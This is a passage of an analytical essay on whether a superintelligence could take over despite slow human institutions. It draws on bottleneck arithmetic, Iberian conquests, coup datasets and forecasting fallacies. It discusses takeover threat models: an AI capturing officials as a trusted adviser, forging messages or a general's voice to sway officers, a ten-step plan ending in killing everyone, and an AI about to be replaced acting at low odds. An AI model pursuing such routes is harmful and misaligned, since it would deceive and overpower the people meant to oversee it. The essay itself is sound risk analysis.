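| Need for data | Physicists lack the data to choose between theories | AI speeds up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little |
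| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, habits, the behaviour of governments | Better trial systems, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back severely at first, and then less as it finds ways round them. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responds that human imperfections and institutional constraints are more binding than he thinks, so progress will be slower. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress.

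The fourth limit works differently from the others when an AI opposes human institutions. Amodei says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its way, and that unaligned AI belongs in a discussion of risks. His list therefore describes the limits on an AI that respects the rules. A hostile AI would still have to wait for cells to grow, but it would obey the law on clinical trials only as far as it feared the consequences of breaking it.

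### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A **bottleneck** is a step that limits the pace of a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and that an AI does the thinking s times as fast as people do. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) for everything else plus p/s for the thinking. The speed-up is therefore

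1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If thinking takes 30% of a project's time, p is 0.3. A mind that thinks ten times as fast makes the whole project about 1.37 times as fast. An infinitely fast mind makes it 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast, so a ten-year project still takes seven years.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
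| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once s is large, the result depends much more on p than on s. This is a problem for authors who describe a mind's speed in detail but say nothing about how people spend their time.

Amodei predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Under the formula, this tenfold speed-up is possible only if thinking takes at least 90% of the time. He has some evidence that delays in biology often come from a shortage of ideas. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, and they were not waiting for a permit during that time.

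He also expects AI to work on many discoveries at once. The formula gives the time for one project, but a thousand year-long projects running at once still produce a thousand results a year. This helps a country that wants as many cures as possible, but not someone who needs one particular result quickly.

### What the formula holds fixed

Amdahl's law treats everything other than thinking as a fixed block of time, but people can change the order of the steps, how long they take, and whether they are required at all. A hypothetical drug might need three years of thinking, four years of trials, two years to build a factory and one year of official review, with each step starting when the previous one ends.

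| Changes, each added to those above it | Years | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 7 | 1.43 |
| Factory and review proceed alongside the trials | 4 | 2.5 |
| Trials take one year | 2 | 5 |
| Nobody requires trials | 2 | 5 |

The last change saves no time because the factory has become the bottleneck. Reordering the steps saves as much time here as the AI does. If people did the thinking at the usual speed but built the factory and reviewed the drug during the trials, the project would take 3 + 4 = 7 years, the same as with infinitely fast thinking and no other change.

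Intelligence can also shorten clinical trials, a step that involves little thinking, by producing better drugs. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect divided by the ordinary variation between patients. A drug with three times the effect therefore needs about a ninth as many patients. But a rare side effect is just as hard to find in a good drug as in a poor one, and a treatment for ageing may take decades to test whatever its designers do.

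### A vaccine in eleven months

The development of one Covid-19 vaccine provides a real test of such scenarios. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later, drawing on years of research on related viruses. The US regulator authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the genome appeared. Instant design would have saved two of those days, or about 0.6%.

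Yet the vaccine arrived many years sooner than vaccines usually do, because companies and governments changed the other steps. Companies overlapped testing phases that normally follow one another. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work. The regulator granted an emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval.

Amodei gives the approval time as nine months, presumably counting from the first injections in March, and thinks about two months would arguably have been enough. Approval in two months would have required a different standard of proof, because volunteers received two doses four weeks apart and the regulator wanted a typical volunteer to have two months of follow-up after the second. Those waits alone add up to about three months.

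Anyone who had predicted in January 2020 that a COVID-19 vaccine would take the usual time would have been badly wrong, and so would anyone who thought that only the speed of research mattered. Governments wanted the vaccine and changed the process themselves, so nobody had to outwit the regulator. The case is good evidence that institutions can move quickly when they want to, but weak evidence about whether a clever outsider could make them.

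Other steps have barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks have become obvious. Amodei names nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but achieved much less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. This shows that the hospital still wants people to do part of the work, but not that each scan takes as long as before.

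Nobody can say how often the steps change, because there are so few cases and all of them were chosen to make a point. In the pandemic, unlike in air traffic control, people were dying every day that the vaccine was late, and governments agreed on what they wanted and would pay almost anything for it. A superintelligence might produce similar conditions by offering a cure for cancer, but presumably not by asking permission to build its own army.

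### Ways round an institution

An AI, or a person who controls one, might also avoid a slow institution without speeding it up.

The most direct way around institutional rules is to suspend them. Governments can do this through emergency declarations and executive orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as bypassing the normal processes of governance. They think decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have made those processes so difficult for the US government to use that unilateral executive action looks attractive. If they are right, officials may be most tempted to suspend the most rigid institutions, and a scenario in which Congress blocks everything should include a president who acts without congressional approval.

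A project can also move. Amodei suggests that AI could help to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. A company that wants to run a trial needs only one country to agree. If each of 50 countries independently had a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one agreeing would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The true figure would be lower because real governments copy one another. Approval in one country also does not allow a company to sell the drug in the others. Relocation works well for software and experiments but badly for a water system, which has to be in the city that needs the water.

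Capture means an agency keeps its powers but comes to serve those it is supposed to supervise. In the United States, Boeing's own employees carried out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX airliner on the regulator's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This may not count as full capture, but every certificate was in order. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gets what it wants in a similar way, as a trusted adviser. An author who says the AI "still needs a permit" should therefore also say who advises the official who grants it.

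Finally, people might hand over control voluntarily. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without a hostile AI or a seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. A government has to keep its taxpayers and soldiers reasonably content, and a company needs workers. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that do not, so each has a reason to hand over the next task. These changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can still spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible without anyone planning it.

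In this scenario, elections and permit hearings could still take place on schedule. Slow adoption of AI would delay the outcome without preventing it. The argument is weakest on what voters do in the meantime. While elections still decide who governs, voters could elect governments that tax AI companies heavily or reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to assume that voters will miss the danger, or fail to agree on a response, until a government can safely ignore them. Competition between countries makes this more likely, since each may fear that restrictions would leave it weaker than its rivals.

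### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat slow institutions as the danger. They ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon less than four years later. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

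If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to understand each invention before they had to decide what to do about it. A law that now takes two years to pass would pass only after twenty years' worth of new technology.

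Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the thought experiment assumes the speed of technological change. If institutions hold back the spread of inventions, a century's worth cannot reach the public in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly allow for this, expecting progress to be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. But this unevenness could make things worse, because trials and permits would delay a vaccine but not a cyberweapon, whose designer would not apply for a permit.

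The missile crisis also depended on physical bottlenecks. Soviet ships needed days to reach the American blockade, and the two governments used that time to exchange letters. The same crisis could fit into 31 hours only if the ships sailed ten times as fast. The comparison fits a cyberattack better, since no ships have to cross an ocean.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that institutions could become faster. They want governments to remove rules that make it hard for officials to use advanced AI, test AI tools for making decisions, and start work early on laws for new problems, such as who may claim resources in space. They think superintelligent advisers could help significantly, but that human brains and fixed political schedules would still limit how fast anyone could make a good decision. Early laws also help only with foreseeable problems. In 1925, for example, no government had a reason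 to draft rules for nuclear weapons.

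## Conquests and coups as evidence

People who think a superintelligence could win often cite historical cases in which a few hundred outsiders brought down a state of millions. These cases seem to show skill beating far greater resources. The governments involved were real and made their own mistakes, whereas the author of a thought experiment decides how quickly, if at all, the institutions respond.

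### Three Iberian commanders

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, based an argument on three conquerors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and ruled the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca.

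Kokotajlo says he wrote *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* in response to a simplistic model of military takeovers, in which whoever takes over the world needs more power than everyone else combined, and so must start as a superpower or grow much faster than all its rivals. The three commanders had a tiny fraction of their opponents' power. Their technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, and Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed. Cortés also had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro ended up in a civil war with his partners. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without miraculous weapons or irresistible persuasion, if it were as cunning relative to its enemies as these men were relative to theirs.

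To show that weapons were not enough, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. But the two groups would have differed in reputation as well as experience. The warriors would have belonged to a city that its neighbours already knew and perhaps feared, whereas the Spaniards may have looked like useful allies, too few to be dangerous.

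Kokotajlo denies that he picked cases to suit his argument. He says that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that he found Albuquerque only after predicting a third. This is decent evidence that Iberians of the period shared some advantage. However, he was looking for another success, so his search would not have turned up failures. He also says that the conquistadors had few failed attempts, but the records contradict this.

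*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI, lists thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical parallels for each. Its examples of takeover include the Norman conquest of England and the Bolsheviks' occupation of Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations in 1917. Others are the British East India Company, a trading firm that acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him in 2023. The essay successfully shows that fears about superintelligence extend familiar patterns, but these cases have little in common beyond their outcome. The East India Company's rise took generations and is closer to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to a war.

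### How Pizarro took Peru

Pizarro's famous expedition was his third. On the first, in 1524, hunger and fighting turned him back well short of the Inca empire. On the second, he reached the Inca port of Tumbes and took away boys to train as interpreters. He then went to Spain for a royal licence.

Meanwhile the emperor Huayna Capac died, probably of a European disease that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, though historians disagree about this. His sons Huáscar and Atahualpa fought over the succession, and Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro marched inland in 1532. John Hemming describes what happened next in *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970):

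1. Atahualpa was resting near the town of Cajamarca with an army of at least 40,000. An envoy had inspected the Spaniards and thought they would be easy to overpower, so Atahualpa let them come.
2. On 16 November he entered the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards, who had hidden in the buildings around it, charged with horses, swords and a few guns. They killed thousands of people and captured Atahualpa without losing a man.
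3. Atahualpa went on giving orders from captivity. He had his subjects collect a huge ransom in gold and silver, and he had Huáscar killed, which removed the other obvious leader of a resistance.
4. Reinforcements roughly doubled Pizarro's force in April 1533. In July the Spaniards executed Atahualpa.
5. They marched on the capital, Cuzco, with help from the Huanca and other peoples who resented Inca rule. Many of Huáscar's supporters welcomed them as liberators. Pizarro put another of Huayna Capac's sons, Manco, on the throne.
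6. Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged about 190 Spaniards and their local allies in Cuzco. His generals had learned to deal with cavalry, and they destroyed several relief columns by trapping them in gorges and rolling rocks onto them. The siege still failed, but an Inca state survived at Vilcabamba until 1572.

The capture took an afternoon, but the conquest took forty years, and it's hard to say when in that time Spanish control became irreversible.

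### What decided the outcome

Pizarro deserves credit for the interpreters and the ambush. Writers often say he copied Cortés, who had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that Spaniards had routinely seized local rulers in the Caribbean before either man did it, and that neither man was exceptional. This fits Kokotajlo's view that the Spaniards won partly through experience, and Atahualpa, as far as anyone knows, had never heard of Mexico.

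The Inca civil war was a stroke of luck for Pizarro, who did not start it. He arrived when the winner had not yet secured the south and the losers wanted revenge. A few years earlier, he would have faced an undivided empire.

The role of disease is harder to assess. One of Kokotajlo's readers objected that disease had destroyed American societies before the Spaniards fought them. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque won without it, and that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas far stronger than the invaders. The reader thought that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, which reduces its strength by much more than 90%. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos and disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the conquests. In Peru, most of the deaths came after 1532, so the army at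 Cajamarca was not a remnant. Disease probably helped Pizarro mainly by killing an emperor and so starting the civil war, and that disruption is a good reason to keep the caveat.

Local allies did much of the fighting. Kokotajlo himself estimates that they made up 98% of Cortés's army. The Spaniards' accounts tend to leave them out because, according to Restall, conquistadors wrote to the crown to claim rewards for what they had done. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, a student history, adds that the Spaniards presented their conquest of Mexico as a just war. The Huanca recorded on knotted cords the men and supplies they had given Pizarro, and later used these records to claim compensation in a Spanish court.

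The siege of Cuzco is the best test of how much weapons mattered, because by then the Incas had lost their illusions about the Spaniards and had largely stopped fighting each other. A small garrison with steel, horses and local allies still held out for ten months, so surprise cannot fully explain Spanish success. Restall considers steel swords more important than guns or horses, and lists them with disease and native disunity as the main causes. He thinks an expedition lacking any of these three would very probably have failed.

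Kokotajlo says that his conclusion is even stronger if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, because they won with less. That would be true if some other skill made up the difference, but if luck or disease did, the conclusion is weaker, because an AI could not count on similar conditions, such as a civil war in progress.

### The expeditions that failed

Suppose 200 small expeditions set out to conquer an empire and five succeeded, a success rate of 2.5%. The same five successes would mean a rate of 50% if ten had set out, and 0.25% if 2,000 had. An essay describing only those five would read the same in each case. Choosing cases by how they ended is called selection on the outcome, and it removes the information needed to work out the odds.

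Looking only at successes also makes it hard to tell why the winners won. Suppose that four of the five successful commanders kidnapped a ruler. Those five cases can't show whether kidnapping improved a commander's chances, because that depends on how many of the 195 failures also tried it. If 156 did, the method worked 4 times in 160, or 2.5% of the time, and commanders who did without it succeeded at the same rate, once in 40. If only ten did, it worked 4 times in 14, or 29% of the time, against about 0.5% for everyone else.

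There are real failures to set beside most of the famous successes:

| Success | Similar attempt that failed |
| --- | --- |
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men; four survived |
| Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States, 1539–43; he died, and about half of them got out |
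| Albuquerque at Goa and Malacca, 1510–11 | Albuquerque himself at Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513 |
| William of Normandy at Hastings, October 1066 | Harald Hardrada of Norway, who invaded England the month before and died in battle |
| The Bolsheviks in Petrograd, 1917 | Estonian communists, who tried to seize Tallinn in December 1924 and lost within hours |
| The East India Company in Bengal, 1757 | The same company's war against the Mughal empire, 1686–90, which ended with a fine and a plea for pardon |

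The table is also a biased sample, since every failure in it resembles a well-known success. But it does show that Kokotajlo was wrong to suggest that the conquistadors had few failed attempts.

De Soto had been a captain at Cajamarca, and he used the same method of taking chiefs hostage, with more than three times as many men as Pizarro had there. This got him food and porters but no empire, because no single chief commanded the region. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that de Soto found no empire to conquer, but that would mean the conquerors' success depended a good deal on what kind of institution they attacked. Pizarro could rule through Atahualpa because millions of people were used to obeying one man. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no such ruler, resisted the Spaniards for centuries.

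### A fuller list

Nobody has a complete list of attempted conquests, but political scientists have come much closer to one for attempted coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier lists, some of which included only successes, and checked doubtful entries against news archives and other historical accounts. They removed mutinies, popular uprisings and invasions. They also removed plots that nobody acted on, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. That left 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

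The success rate has barely changed since then. A later version of the list has 491 attempts and 245 successes. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports 112 attempts and 111 successes in Africa up to 2025. The 112 are presumably the failures, which would put the African rate just under half as well. These totals may change, because Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

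The success rate of coups also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, another list, from the University of Illinois, covers 1945 to early 2026 and includes conspiracies that never led to an attempt.

| What counts as a try | Tries | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overt attempts, 1950–2010 (Powell and Thyne) | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Overt attempts, later version of the same list | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
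| Attempted and realized coups (Cline Center) | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| The same, plus known conspiracies (Cline Center) | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |

Plots abandoned without anyone noticing appear in no list, so the true success rate per plot must be lower than 40.7%, by an unknown amount. The average government's risk in a given year is smaller still. Since 1950 there have been more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), with about 4 coup attempts and 2 successful coups per 100 country-years.

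These figures do not mean that an AI would have an even chance. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects their own weighing of risk and reward rather than the strength of the regimes they attack. In a simple version of this idea, a plotter gains G from success and loses L from failure, and acts once the chance of success p satisfies

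p > L / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the plotter needs at least a 50% chance of success to act. If the loss is nine times the gain, the plotter waits for 90%. An AI that expected to remain in use for years could wait for very good odds, while one that expected its developers to replace it next month would have little to lose and might act at 5%. A forecast of whether an attempt would succeed therefore depends partly on what the AI expects to happen if it does nothing.

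The coups counted as successful in these lists also fell far short of a takeover. Bolivia alone had 23 attempts, 11 of them successful, which could hardly have happened if the winners had gained irreversible control. By definition, all the plotters worked inside the state, so the closest parallel among the AI stories is the programme head in Dickens's DARPA scenario, or a trusted adviser such as Agent-5. A system that escapes onto rented servers is in a very different position.

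### What successful plotters do

With a list that includes failures, researchers can ask what sets the successes apart. Naunihal Singh did this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviews with officers in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises the findings. Most officers told Singh that they had backed whichever side they expected to win, whatever their politics. The outcome of a coup therefore depends mainly on which side officers expect to win. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers because they can more easily persuade others that the outcome is settled, and plotters who seize a broadcasting station do best to announce that they have already won.

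The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced people that the troops were deserting, and the plotters lost confidence and called off their attack on parliament.

Orbach, a historian of military revolts, thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the period he studies excludes older coups in which beliefs mattered a great deal. Japanese rebels had occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936 and were winning over undecided officers when the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. Officers who believed the emperor was divine could no longer support the rebels. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

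Singh's officers followed the side they thought others would follow, so an AI that is good at persuasion might not have to change anyone's opinion of it. It could forge messages or imitate a general's voice to make officers think that others would follow its side. But Turkey's plotters failed partly because they could not silence the other side, and an AI would have the same difficulty in a country where officials can check a message in person or over a separate channel.

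Governments can learn from past conquests and coups without knowing how often such attacks succeed. Pizarro exploited an empire that obeyed one captive man, subjects who wanted revenge on their rulers, and officials who had no experience of his methods. Coup plotters exploit officers who cannot find out what other officers intend to do. A government can look for these weaknesses in itself and address them, for example by deciding in advance who takes command if someone captures or impersonates its leader. Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed would also require evidence from failed attacks.

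### A gap larger than any in the record

People who cite conquests reply that the gap between a superintelligence and humanity would be far larger than the gap between Pizarro and Atahualpa, so the failures of de Soto and Narváez are weak evidence about its chances. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a superintelligence would have a much greater advantage in foresight than Cortés had.

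That may be true, but history cannot support it. Pizarro was no more intelligent than Atahualpa, as far as anyone can tell. His advantages were steel, horses and experience. None of the conquests or coups in these lists set a more intelligent species against a less intelligent one. The nearest cases are people's dealings with other animals, and those animals had no armies, courts or allies. The reply therefore depends on the premise that the more intelligent side wins conflicts, which needs its own argument.

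Even a large advantage in weapons does not reliably lead to conquest. European armies had a greater technical advantage in the 1890s than in the 1530s, and they used it to conquer most of Africa. But Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles and artillery and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan, which American warships had forced to open its ports in the 1850s, rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines and was never colonised. Unlike the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the 1530s, both countries had years to prepare and foreign suppliers willing to sell to them.

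Kokotajlo's original argument avoids the problem because he claims that even a small advantage can be enough. The AI he describes stays within the range of the historical record, so the failed expeditions count against his argument.

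## From a persuasive story to a probability

There are no past contests between superintelligences and governments to count, so people who want to know how likely a takeover is usually end up judging a story about one. Psychologists have found that people often rate an event as more likely when a story adds details to it, although each added detail can only make the whole story less likely.

### Why details help a story

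The probability that two things both happen cannot be greater than the probability that one of them does (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

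The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda. A causal link can mislead people in the same way. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had one. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. A takeover story consists largely of such causal links, since each event gives a reason for the next.

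Professional forecasters made the same error in July 1982. Tversky and Kahneman studied 115 forecasters at a congress in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension.

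No forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted himself. The two averages still can't both be right, because a suspension for any reason must be at least as likely as a suspension after an invasion. But the experiment does not show whether 0.47% was too high or 0.14% too low. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case reading the story made the second group consider a real danger. Takeover stories may likewise make readers overestimate the danger, or they may correct an estimate that was too low because readers had never thought of a way it could happen.

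One check is to ask the same person for the probability of a takeover by any route, and then for the probability of the takeover in the story. If the second number is higher, at least one of them has to change.

Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. Explaining the victory as well as imagining it made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record for the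 team.

Repeatedly imagining a future event makes it seem more plausible. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, participants rated events they had imagined often as more plausible, on average, than events they had imagined less often (2.93 versus 2.60). People who have spent years working on takeover scenarios, or explaining why institutions always cope, may therefore find those outcomes more plausible than they did at first, even without new evidence.

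Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make plans look too likely to succeed. A plan with seven steps that each work 90% of the time fails slightly more often than it succeeds, because 0.9^7 is 0.48. But each way for it to fail has only a 10% chance, so none of them makes a convincing story. This should make us more doubtful about both an AI's ten-step plan for taking over the world and a human plan in which engineers notice the danger, the company tells the government, ministers agree, and everyone shuts the AI down in time.

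Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, has given the same warning. In *Burdensome Details*, he asks a futurist who predicts an arms race with China how anyone could know it will be China. He argues that every extra detail burdens the forecast and needs its own evidence.

### A poll about a ten-step takeover

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz polled people on Twitter to find out which part of a takeover they doubted. He asked them to assume a superintelligence that was loose on the internet, much faster and cleverer than humans, able to copy itself, and determined to kill everyone. He did not let it improve itself or develop fundamentally new technology, because he wanted to avoid arguments about miraculous inventions.

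The AI follows a deliberately simple ten-step plan. It earns money, pays or persuades people to work for it, and uses them to get things done. It stops other superintelligences from existing, gathers more power, and repeats these steps as necessary. People notice but do not shut down the internet or ban computers. The AI's human followers take control of the world, the AI automates the infrastructure it needs, and finally it kills everyone. Assuming that the previous steps had succeeded, respondents could answer that each step would work with more than 90% probability, would probably work, or probably would not work.

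The most common objection was to stopping rival AIs, a step on which 43.7% said yes and 48.6% said no. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the important step, because rival superintelligences could fight back. When he asked about the whole plan, 34.1% thought the AI was favoured to win and 49.1% thought it was not.

These are percentages of people, so they do not mean the AI has a 34.1% chance. The people follow one blogger's posts, and Mowshowitz does not claim they represent the public.

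Multiplying the percentages for the ten steps is not a good test of whether people's answers are consistent, because the same people may doubt every step. Mowshowitz notes that the product gives the AI much worse odds than respondents gave it when he asked directly. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people accept all ten steps and the other 30 reject all ten. Each step gets 70% support, and 0.7^10 is less than 3%, although 70% of people believe in the whole plan. Something like this seems to have happened in the poll, since Mowshowitz infers that mostly the same 30% of people doubted each of the last five steps.

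Respondents also seem not to have assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. About a third doubted that the AI could kill everyone even after it had taken control of the world and automated everything it needed. Some of them may have rejected the whole idea of such an AI. Mowshowitz concluded that a poll of this kind cannot produce real conditional probabilities.

### When multiplying is correct

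The probability that a whole plan succeeds is

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

This formula is always true. If each of these ten conditional probabilities is 0.9, the plan has a 0.9^10 = 0.35 chance of success.

If 0.9 is instead the unconditional probability of each step, we know much less. At one extreme, all ten steps might fail in the same 10% of possible futures, and the AI wins in the other 90%. At the other, each step might fail in a different 10%, so exactly one step fails in every future and the AI never wins. The probability that the plan works could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.9.

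| Unconditional probability of each of ten steps | Product | Lowest possible chance that all succeed | Highest possible chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Takeover stories are probably nearer the upper end, because the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is so capable that each step works 99% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is only slightly better than people and each step works 50% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 74.5% chance of working. Multiplying ten of these together, as if the steps were independent, gives about 5%. The correct answer is about 45%, almost all of it from the case in which the AI is very capable.

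If we then see the AI complete five steps, we should be about 97% sure that it is the very capable kind, and give the sixth step a 97% chance as well. So most of the uncertainty in this example is about how capable the AI is, and hardly any is about the individual steps. An author who spends ten pages on the steps and one sentence on the AI's capability therefore leaves most of the uncertainty unaddressed.

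### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Yudkowsky's post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* revisited the forecast after Trump had passed four stages. By Silver's estimates, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

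Yudkowsky used this to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as saying that the main error is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. If Trump has already won several primaries, then Republican voters like him more than Silver had expected, so he is more likely to pass the later stages.

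Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance of the nomination in advance. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so the nomination alone does not prove Silver wrong. His mistake was thinking that Trump would still have only even odds at the fifth stage after passing the first four.

Two other errors make the final number too small. People are reluctant to give any stage a probability of 98%, even when that is the right estimate. Ten stages at 98% multiply to 82%, whereas ten at a more modest-looking 80% multiply to 11%. People also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. For example, an AI that cannot stop its rivals might make a deal with them.

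*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite trick, inflating a probability by listing many ways for an event to happen. If an AI has ten independent ways to take over and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But if all ten would fail for the same reason, such as an inability to operate in secret, the chance may be little more than 10%. An author can therefore lower the estimate by adding steps or raise it by adding routes, without learning anything about AI.

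The formula for breaking a forecast into steps is correct and often the only way to see where two people disagree, though some people have concluded that nobody should use it. It is safer to make a direct estimate as well, and to repeat the calculation with fewer steps. If the answers differ greatly, the forecaster does not yet have a consistent view.

### Foreseeing the end without the path

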